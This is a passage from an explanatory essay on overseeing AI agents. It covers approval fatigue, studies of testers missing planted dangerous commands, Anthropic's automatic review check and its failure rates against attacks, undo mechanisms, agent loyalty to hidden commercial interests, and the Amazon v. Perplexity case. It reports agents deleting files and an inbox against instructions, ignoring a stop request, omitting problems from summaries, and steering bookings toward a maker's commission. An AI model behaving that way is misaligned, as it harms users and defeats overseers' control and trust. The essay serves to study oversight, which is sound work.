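- Watching: the agent deletes files without asking, but she follows its progress and can interrupt it.
- Review: she reads the log or looks through the folder after the agent has finished.
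- Undoing: she restores a file that the agent should have kept.

Approving actions takes the user's time even if the agent makes no mistakes. Watching the agent takes less effort per action, but the user has to react in time to stop a mistake, such as deleting a file. Reviewing actions afterward doesn't prevent mistakes by itself, but without it the user may never learn that there is something to undo.

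Many people combine these methods. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result afterwards. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of developers, found that they often reviewed an agent's work afterwards but rarely watched it in real time. The findings may differ because the studies asked different questions, since someone can occasionally stop an agent without watching it most of the time.

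### A human in the loop

A system has a human in the loop if a person has to approve its actions or can intervene before they take effect. People often assume that this keeps the agent under control. The assumption depends on four premises:

1. The person sees the action.
2. She can judge whether it is right.
3. She pays attention to it.
4. She can stop it.

If any one of these fails, a harmful action goes ahead. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, she would stop only 0.9^4, or about 66%, of harmful actions.

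### Seeing the action

Many users let agents take most actions without asking for approval. According to Anthropic's August post on auto mode, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Some of these rules allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

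A prompt may also show a command without showing its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 an uninformative prompt contributed to the damage. For example, a request to run an installation script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script will do. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often prompts prevent damage.

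Watching an agent work has similar problems. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents that operate a computer screen, through a common layout that shows the agent's written plan next to its live actions. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Watching is harder still when an agent starts other agents. One practitioner that Salerno and colleagues interviewed said it was practically impossible to tell what the additional agents were doing.

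### Judging it

Even a clear description of an action may not be enough to judge it, because the relevant information may lie elsewhere, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. In the pottery example, a prompt for a €240 transfer could accurately show the amount and recipient without telling the user that the agent took them from last year's flyer.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well people judge actions they can easily understand. The 113 participants lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks. Every prompt described the action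 in ordinary language.

Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. In the third, participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
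|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automatic review with referrals | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The automatic review referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. Standing rules did worst, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent did ask, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. They may have felt protected by the rules they had written, but the experiment doesn't test this. Participants in all three groups reported feeling a high degree of control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much overreach a person stops.

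These figures probably overstate the failures of judgement. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, but a participant may have wanted it anyway. Most people who saw the request let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which doesn't seem like a mistake. Someone who reads "buy a $25 lounge pass" and accepts has arguably authorised the purchase, and in the simulation they weren't spending real money. This explains less easily why about a third of those who approved every action let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

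### Paying attention

Approval fatigue sets in when people have answered so many prompts that they stop looking closely at what they approve. The problem predates AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* summarises earlier research showing that few people read the permission screens when they install an app, and that people tend to accept familiar-looking consent dialogs. Agents make the problem worse because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues, the user has to oversee the agent while pursuing her own goal.

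*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet and outside services.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote for them were not clearly more careful about approving agents' actions: 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice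 involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though people who follow the subject may be more candid about their habits.

Approval rates alone are weak evidence of whether users pay attention, because measuring attention requires knowing which requests were dangerous. In Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This is consistent with inattention, but an attentive user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the requests were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they clearly read some of what they see. But a plan is easier to disagree with than a routine command, and a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different approach.

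### The planted command

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester answered.

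Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The automatic check in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that it had allowed. The rest of the table follows from these numbers:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
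| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check caught 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands (89.6%), six more than the check alone (89.0%). If the testers had caught their usual 13.6% of the 116 commands that the check missed, they would have added about 16. Those commands were therefore probably harder for people to recognise as well, and a person who tends to miss the same things as the check is a weak backup for it.

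The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the result, since the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

The testers may have missed so many dangerous commands because they weren't working on their own projects. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably look more closely. Anthropic ran the study to support a product decision, and doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused or how many different dangerous commands it used. Yan's participants stopped about 60% of overreaching actions when they were asked to approve every action. The two rates aren't directly comparable, but Yan's participants did better with only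 18 prompts, all in plain language, so 13.6% probably isn't a fixed limit on human attention. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is still large enough that the check probably beats a person clicking through routine prompts. This doesn't show that it beats an expert who carefully reads a single important request.

Anthropic also points to the flagged sessions from May and June, in which serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). The gap persisted at every severity level the company tested. These rates don't show how common harm is in each mode, because they depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flag. Suppose the two modes had the same number of sessions, with 63 seriously harmful ones in each. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even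 though both modes were equally dangerous. Users also chose their own mode, so those in auto mode may have had different skills or tasks.

### Stopping it

Yan recounts a case in which an AI safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to. Both instructions were only text for the model to interpret. A stop button is more reliable if pressing it makes the host stop forwarding tool calls, because this works whatever the model does.

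Even with a good stop button, a user may not stop an agent in time. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted, according to Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy. The longest 0.1% of these turns lasted more than 45 minutes in early January. The user may have no time to react during a short turn and may well have left her desk during a long one.

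Because an agent may try another route after a refusal, Salerno and colleagues recommend that hosts let users choose between rejecting a single action and ruling out the whole approach.

### Growing trust or fading attention

Anthropic's February study also found that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they use full automatic approval more and interrupt more often. At the time, the product asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

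The agent also interrupts its own work. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while requests for approval made up 11%. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask when it should.

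People were less involved in more complex tasks. Claude's ratings suggested that, in other companies' products, a person took part in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic interprets this mostly as growing trust. A new user checks every step because she doesn't yet know what the agent does well. Later she lets it work and steps in when something looks wrong. Data from the company's staff fit this account. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

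The same figures could also reflect fading attention. A user who approves everything automatically has no prompts to refuse, so she can only stop the agent mid-task by interrupting it. The interruption rate could therefore rise even if she watched no more closely than before. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%.

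It is also unclear how much individual users changed. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have liked automatic approval from the start.

Independent evidence gives some support to the less favourable reading. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give agents more autonomy compensate with closer review or stronger safeguards. Developers who gave more autonomy also tended to approve without close review more often. Still, 57% of respondents said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. They most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than asked (51%). Only 34% had intervened because of a risky or destructive command.

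Both readings are probably true of different people, and even of the same person at different times of day. On the available evidence, experienced users are fairly good at noticing when an agent is going in the wrong direction, but there is much less reason to think they would notice one dangerous command among a hundred harmless ones.

### Automatic review as the default

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by letting a model do most of the approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a preview on 24 March, and all users got access on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, unless the user had already chosen another mode. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, extending the change to many people who don't write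 code.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that normally lets the agent read files, and edit those inside the user's project, without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside services, go to a separate model for approval. This model makes a quick decision first and reasons at length only if the action looks suspicious. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval.

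The instructions for this model consist of a fixed part, which is the same for everyone, and three lists that users can edit: which systems to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. The fixed part determines how to interpret the user's words. Anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion of branches (parallel versions of a program's code). The check might likewise stop the deletion in the file server example until the user confirmed it.

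If the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

With manual approval, the user decides each case by her own standards, if she reads the prompt. In auto mode, Anthropic decides in advance what counts as danger or consent, and its model applies those rules to each action. The user can edit the lists but not the fixed part, and most people probably leave the defaults alone. The company can also make the rules stricter or looser for everyone with a single update. It has an interest in the outcome, since it advertises auto mode as a way to let agents work longer without interruption.

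The check also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's published tests of the original version, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 calls by the company's own staff. It missed nine of 52 real cases (17%) in which Claude had gone too far, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that staff examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic described auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on important systems, and in August it still recommended that users review changes to such systems themselves.

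The company has since improved the check with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which tested it with artificial attacks. The share of attacks that got past it fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were unusually difficult, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

Anthropic's staff told Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, he had earlier objected that an AI check can't guarantee the same answer every time. He would rather rely on a sandbox with fixed rules. Resilient Cyber replies that many developers would otherwise run agents with no checks at all, and recommends using both an AI check and a sandbox. They complement each other because a sandbox can reliably keep an agent out of the payroll system but can't tell whether "clean up my old files" covers a particular tax return.

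### Fewer questions and better ones

A host can also keep the user in charge but ask for her approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model, rather than a study of people, to argue that asking a tired reviewer more often can make an agent less safe.

The testers' results illustrate how this might happen. Suppose a person catches 17% of dangerous actions in her first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If an agent asks about all 100 of its actions, and the dangerous ones are spread evenly, she catches (17% + 5%) / 2 = 11% of them on average. If a filter instead picks ten actions to ask about, and these include 90% of the dangerous ones, she catches 0.9 × 17%, or about 15%. The filter could miss up to a third of the dangerous actions and still do better than asking about everything. But 15% is still very low, so the questions also need to be easier to answer.

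TechTargetジャパン's *頻繁な承認が生む“確認疲れ” 「MCP」を安全に使う権限管理とは* (2026) warns that limiting approval prompts to important operations may not be enough, because users may still confirm them as a formality if an agent performs many such operations through MCP.

Another option is to have the user approve a plan. This takes one decision instead of dozens, and the user makes it while changing direction is still easy. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing the plan before any important work begins, then asking again if a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the normal scope. Developers seem to want something similar. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when their instructions were ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and others in which 48 participants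 preferred confirming at points during the task to confirming only at the end.

People may prefer an interface without catching more mistakes with it, and more detail doesn't necessarily help either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants used a long display of steps and summaries to check the work of an agent that operates a computer. They missed small errors that had a large effect on the result.

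A plan also can't include what the agent hasn't discovered yet. In the pottery example, "find the course, check the dates, pay the fee" is a sensible plan, and the user would approve it without learning that the flyer is out of date. Asking her again just before the payment could help if the agent showed her the course dates and where it found them, as well as the amount.

### Undoing

A user who can undo an action doesn't have to judge it correctly in advance. *Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of action. With reversible actions, the user can restore the earlier state, for example by moving a file back out of an archive. Compensatable actions leave a lasting effect outside the system, but a second action, such as a message cancelling a mistaken notification, can make up for it. Irreversible actions, such as a completed financial settlement, can be neither reversed nor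 compensated for. The paper recommends that an undo screen state clearly which effects will remain, so that users don't trust it too much.

Suppose the file server moves deleted files to a bin and keeps them for 30 days. If the user notices only half of the wrong deletions in that time, she still saves far more files than she would by approving deletions at the testers' rate of 13.6%, and she answers no prompts. Some developers already rely on being able to undo an agent's actions. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues recovers from an agent's mistakes with backups and version control, which keeps earlier versions of every file.

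The bin works only if the agent can't empty it. PocketOS recovered its data because its hosting provider kept copies that the agent couldn't reach. The user also has to find out about the mistake in time, which depends on review. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues log or audit what their agents do. The agent's summary is a poor substitute for a log, since some recent models tend to leave out problems they ran into.

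Undoing an action can't take back information that has already been shared. *Parallax* (2026) proposes that a system save a copy of a file or setting before any destructive change, but acknowledges that this can't reverse emails already sent or messages already published. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) likewise does not accept a restored file as proof that a disclosure has been undone. If an agent emails a user's lease to a stranger and then deletes the user's copy, the user can recover the lease, but the stranger still has a copy.

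Few systems can undo much now. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, calls rollback the rarest capability among the systems it covers. Reversing outside effects, such as payments and deletions, is rarer still. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents with clear limits, visible actions or a way to reverse what they do.

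A host can also use reversibility to decide when to ask for approval. In Anthropic's February study, 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. A host that asked only about those would show about three prompts in every ten sessions of 38 calls, instead of 380 if it asked about every call. But it would have to recognise those calls, and the tool annotations it could use to do so may be missing or wrong.

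Some actions become reversible if the host delays them. It can save an email as a draft, or hold a payment until the evening so that the user can cancel it. Delaying a booking for a pottery course does little harm if there are plenty of places left, but the user could miss out if the course is nearly full.

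## Loyalty, final say and responsibility

A user asks her AI assistant to book a hotel in Lisbon for two nights, close to a conference centre and for at most €200 a night. The assistant books a room five minutes' walk away for €180 a night. An equally good hotel next door cost €170, but the assistant chose the more expensive one because it pays the assistant's maker a 15% commission. The assistant had permission to book, stayed within the budget, understood the request and didn't follow a stranger's hidden instruction. The user also approved the booking after reading a prompt that gave the hotel and the price correctly.

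The user got the hotel booking she asked for but paid €20 too much. An agent is loyal to her if it acts in her interest, rather than someone else's, when deciding anything she didn't specify. Narrower permissions, fewer errors and stronger resistance to attack don't make an agent loyal, and an approval prompt helps only if she knows about the cheaper hotel next door.

### The principal-agent problem

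The principal-agent problem arises when one person relies on another whose interests differ from hers and whose work she can't fully observe. For example, waiting another month might raise the price of a house by €10,000, but an estate agent on a 2% commission would earn only €200 of that and may advise the seller to take the first offer. The usual remedies are to watch the agent more closely or to pay the agent in a way that aligns both parties' interests.

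Neither remedy carries over easily to software. The interests that compete with the user's belong to the people who build the agent, run it or pay to influence it. She can't offer the agent a bonus for good work, and she rarely has any say in how its maker earns money. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) points out another difference. In the economic version of the problem, the principal's preferences are assumed to be known, and the difficulty is stopping a self-interested agent from shirking. With an AI agent, the user also has to communicate her preferences, and the agent has to learn them before it can honour them. The paper concludes that people will want AI agents to be capable, knowledgeable and faithful, the same qualities they look for in human agents.

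A simple scoring rule shows how an unfaithful agent might behave. Suppose the host ranks hotels by

score = value to the user + w × commission

where w is the weight that the host's maker gives to its own income. A loyal agent has w = 0. In the Lisbon example, the commission on €360 is €54, and the user would be €20 better off next door. The agent picks the dearer hotel if w × 54 > 20, which means any w above about 0.37.

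At w = 0.5, the commission could cost her at most €27 on this booking, because the agent would choose the better hotel if the loss were any larger. A moderate bias therefore mainly changes close decisions, which she is least likely to question. She has little reason to investigate a loss of €20, but the maker would collect €54 million from a million such bookings. This rule is invented, and a real bias might not be a written rule at all, since it could enter the model through training.

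### Shadow principals

*Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the other parties whose goals an agent may serve, such as developers, platform providers and advertisers. Other parties trained the model and wrote its instructions, and may also decide what information it receives about hotels, while the user believes that the agent works only for her.

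Search engines and social media have long had this problem. Stocker and Lehr think agents differ in how deeply people involve them in their decisions. Someone who reads a page of search results can scroll past the advertisements, but someone who delegates a booking sees only the agent's choice. They also note that people with more skill and money can build or adapt their own agents, so those who use an assistant as it comes are more exposed. A user trusts an agent more the better it serves her, so it can do her more harm if its loyalties change.

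Advertising money may add to the pressure. Advertisers pay websites for people's attention, which the websites lose when an agent browses for its user. Stocker and Lehr expect some companies to move their advertising budgets from websites to AI developers, which would give those companies new and possibly covert ways to influence agents.

A commission doesn't by itself make an agent disloyal. Travel agents relied on commissions for decades, and a user might happily accept a free assistant that earns money from hotels, as long as it tells her about the payments and they don't affect its choice. Competition should also help, since people can leave an assistant that wastes their money. But they will only leave over problems they notice, and the scoring example suggests that they would miss many of them.

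Loyalty also covers what an agent or its host does with information. On 27 November 2026, two Californians sued Perplexity, an AI search company that makes the Comet browser. According to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*, they allege that Comet sent the company the full address of every page they visited after they had switched off its access to their browsing history, even when they weren't using its AI assistant. A page address can contain search terms, so it may reveal an illness or a planned purchase. No court has ruled on the allegations, and the complaint does not establish that Perplexity used the data for advertising. If the allegations are true, Comet served Perplexity against its users' clear choice.

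### Testing an agent's loyalty

The best test of whether commissions influence an agent would keep the hotels, prices and reviews the same and change only which hotel pays a commission. If the agent's choices also change, the commission caused the change. A single user would hardly make enough bookings to run this test. Suppose the agent picks a hotel 50% of the time when the hotel pays no commission and 60% when it does. A tester would need nearly 400 bookings with the commission and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level.

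In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues used this kind of controlled comparison to study how sellers influence shopping agents. They built an artificial online shop and randomly varied each product's position, price, ratings and labels. All the models favoured products in the top row. They were less likely to buy a product with a "sponsored" label and more likely to buy one that the shop endorsed. When another AI system made small changes to a product's description to appeal to AI buyers, the seller could also gain substantially more sales.

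*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulation by Microsoft researchers, had agents shop for customers while other agents sold for businesses. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. A customer with such an agent would often buy from the quickest seller instead of the best one.

The experiments show that a shop can change what an agent buys by rearranging the page, with no hidden instruction and no change to the goods, so even a loyal agent can be easy to steer. Neither experiment shows that a model's maker steered purchases to increase its own income. The models tended to avoid products labelled "sponsored", which counts against a crude bias in favour of advertisers, though a shadow principal would be unlikely to label its influence. Both experiments used models from 2025.

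### Incomplete contracts and the final say

Even a perfectly loyal agent needs somebody to decide what the user's instructions leave open. A user who asks an agent to book a hotel may say nothing about breakfast, noise, the cancellation terms or whether she would walk ten minutes more to save €30. Shahidi and colleagues separate two reasons for such gaps. The user may be unable to state everything she wants, and the agent may misunderstand what she does state. Better models reduce the second problem but not necessarily the first. The size of the gap also depends on the task. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale. A buyer may also care about light, parks and the number of bedrooms, and may not realise it until an agent points out which houses she keeps returning to.

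Contracts between companies are also incomplete. They don't say what should happen in every situation, because nobody can foresee them all or describe them well enough for a court to enforce. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, argued that what matters then is who holds the residual rights of control, the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. They treat these rights as the essence of ownership. For example, a company that rents a machine may use it as the lease allows, and the owner decides everything else.

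*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extended the theory to groups of people who work with the same assets. An owner can exclude others from an asset, which gives her influence over anyone whose work is worth less without it.

The final say affects behaviour before anyone uses it. Suppose a company can spend €60,000 adapting its booking system to one host, and the result would be worth €100,000. If the host's maker can later raise its price or withdraw a feature, the two will have to negotiate again after the company has spent the money. If they split the €100,000 evenly, the company gets €50,000 and loses €10,000 overall, so it won't invest, even though the two together would have gained €40,000. If it can move the system to another host at no cost, it keeps nearly all of the value and goes ahead. MCP makes moving easier, but it doesn't help with a system that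 depends on how one particular model behaves.

The maker of the host usually has the final say over what an ordinary user's agent does. The user can decide what "near the conference centre" means only if she is asked. The maker decides whether to ask her, much as Anthropic decided how its automatic review would interpret vague requests, and can change that decision with an update. If she dislikes the result, she can only stop using the product.

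### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority. Real authority belongs to whoever effectively makes the decision, usually because they know more. A manager who signs every proposal her engineers send has formal authority over the work, but the engineers have much of the real authority.

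Their model fits the hotel booking well. Let E be the probability that the user finds out enough to choose for herself, and e the probability that the agent does. If she is informed, she takes her own best choice, which is worth B to her. If she isn't, she accepts the agent's proposal, which is also her own best choice with probability α and otherwise worth nothing. Her expected benefit is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

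Suppose she studies the hotels herself for one booking in ten, so E = 0.1, while e = 0.95 and B = €100. She approves every booking, but the agent makes the real decision in 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, of cases. With α = 0.6, her expected benefit is about €61. If she studied the hotels three times as often, it would rise to about €70, before subtracting the value of her time. If instead the agent became more loyal and α rose to 0.9, her expected benefit would rise to about €87 with no extra work.

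The parameter α measures how closely the agent's choice matches the user's interest, so it falls when the agent is disloyal and also when it misunderstands that interest. A user who rarely checks the agent's choices depends almost entirely on α.

Several parties share both kinds of authority over a delegated action. In this table, "platform" means the site or service where the agent acts, such as a hotel-booking site.

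| Party | What it has the right to decide | What it may decide in effect |
|---|---|---|
| User | The task, the budget and whether to approve the booking | The choice of hotel, if she knows the alternatives |
| Employer | Which agents its staff may use, and for what work | Little about single bookings, unless somebody reviews them |
| Model provider | The terms of use and when to change or withdraw the model | How the model reads a vague request such as "a decent hotel" |
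| Maker of the host | Which tools the model can use and which calls need approval | Which hotels the user ever hears about |
| Platform | Who may use its site, and on what terms | The order and description of the hotels the agent finds |

The same company can hold several of these positions, as Anthropic does when someone uses a Claude model in Claude Code. The user has the most formal authority over the individual booking, but her real authority depends on information the other parties supply.

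### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over whether a platform has the right to refuse agents. Comet, Perplexity's browser, includes an optional Assistant that can log into a customer's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. According to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard* (2026), Amazon alleged that the Assistant disguised its requests as ordinary browsing, broke the site's terms, sent private account information to Perplexity's servers and continued after several demands to stop.

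Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law from 1986, and its Californian equivalent. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the federal law required Amazon to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's servers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in damages.

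In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could revoke a third party's access even though users had voluntarily shared their passwords. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), nobody had yet applied that rule to AI agents.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that would have kept the Assistant off Amazon's site while the case went on. Perplexity appealed, and temporary stays prevented the order from ever taking effect.

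The appeal depended on how the Assistant works. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, when a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of what her browser displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the browser on her computer carries them out. Perplexity argued that its own machines never entered Amazon's systems and compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in an address automatically. Amazon replied that the actions were Perplexity's because its servers were giving the instructions.

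At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested a different analogy, in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. He said that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy", in remarks that appear on the investor site Stockopedia.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity and cancelled the injunction. The judges reasoned that the law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It was the user who accessed Amazon's site, with a tool made by Perplexity. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges, and applied the rule that courts should read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused.

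Aghion and Tirole's distinction helps explain the disagreement. The user had formal authority over the purchase, since nothing would have happened without her order. Perplexity's servers worked out each step, which gave the company a good deal of real authority. In a passage reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026), the judges acknowledged that the Assistant relied on both, but they still attributed the access to the user.

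The court kept the ruling narrow. It doesn't settle whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, and a footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. The result also depended on the Assistant working through the user's own computer. The argument that an agent is only the user's tool would be weaker for one that runs on its maker's servers and contacts Amazon from there. If courts follow the ruling closely, a user's right to delegate her shopping may depend on the location of a server, which would be odd.

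On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, according to FindLaw (2026). The court left it in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges.

At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about what Perplexity's own employees had done, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had cut some of the amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon may now try to prove those claims, but no court has yet made a final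 ruling on whether Perplexity broke the law.

### A user's choice of helper and a site's terms

On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began to block another agent, Meta's assistant Muse, without waiting for the courts. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that users saw a message saying the agent violated terms that Amazon's customers had agreed to. The August ruling had limited one legal claim, but it gave nobody a right to make Amazon serve an agent, and a site can turn away an agent it can recognise.

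The case for the user starts with the account being hers. She may ask a friend to place an order, or use a browser that fills in forms or reads the page aloud. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that she operates the Assistant in the same sense. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University adds that journalists and researchers also depend on tools that work through volunteers' accounts, and that Amazon's reading of the hacking law would threaten their work. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the appeals judges as saying that the injunction would "impair consumer choice".

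Perplexity said that Amazon objects to shopping agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. A platform that admits its own agent and turns away others can choose which agent advises its customers.

Amazon bases its case on its ownership of the site. It argues that an application that buys from other businesses should identify itself and accept a refusal, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It told reporters that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, appears to capture and store customers' passwords, and ignores people's shopping history when showing them products. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use stored passwords without seeing them.

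The point about identity seems to me the strongest of these objections, in that meeting it burdens honest users least. A site needs to tell agents from people to investigate fraud, limit automated traffic and ask for confirmation when a mistake would be expensive. But a site that can recognise every agent can also refuse them all, so agent makers have a reason to hide theirs. A rule that agents must identify themselves would be easier to accept if sites could turn them away only for stated reasons, such as security.

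Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy, sees no easy answer. If sites can enforce any restriction through their terms, people may unknowingly break contracts whenever they use a new tool. Yet site operators need some legal power to keep out hostile programs, and they will claim more than they need. He also asks what the ruling means for customers, since Amazon might have a claim against the user if she is the one who accessed the site.

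### Contracts that agents make

A user who wants to undo the Lisbon booking would first need to know whether it binds her. In the United States, the starting point is usually the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that 49 states have adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a program that a person uses to act or respond without human review. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they did or read the terms. The user therefore can't escape the booking merely because she never looked at it.

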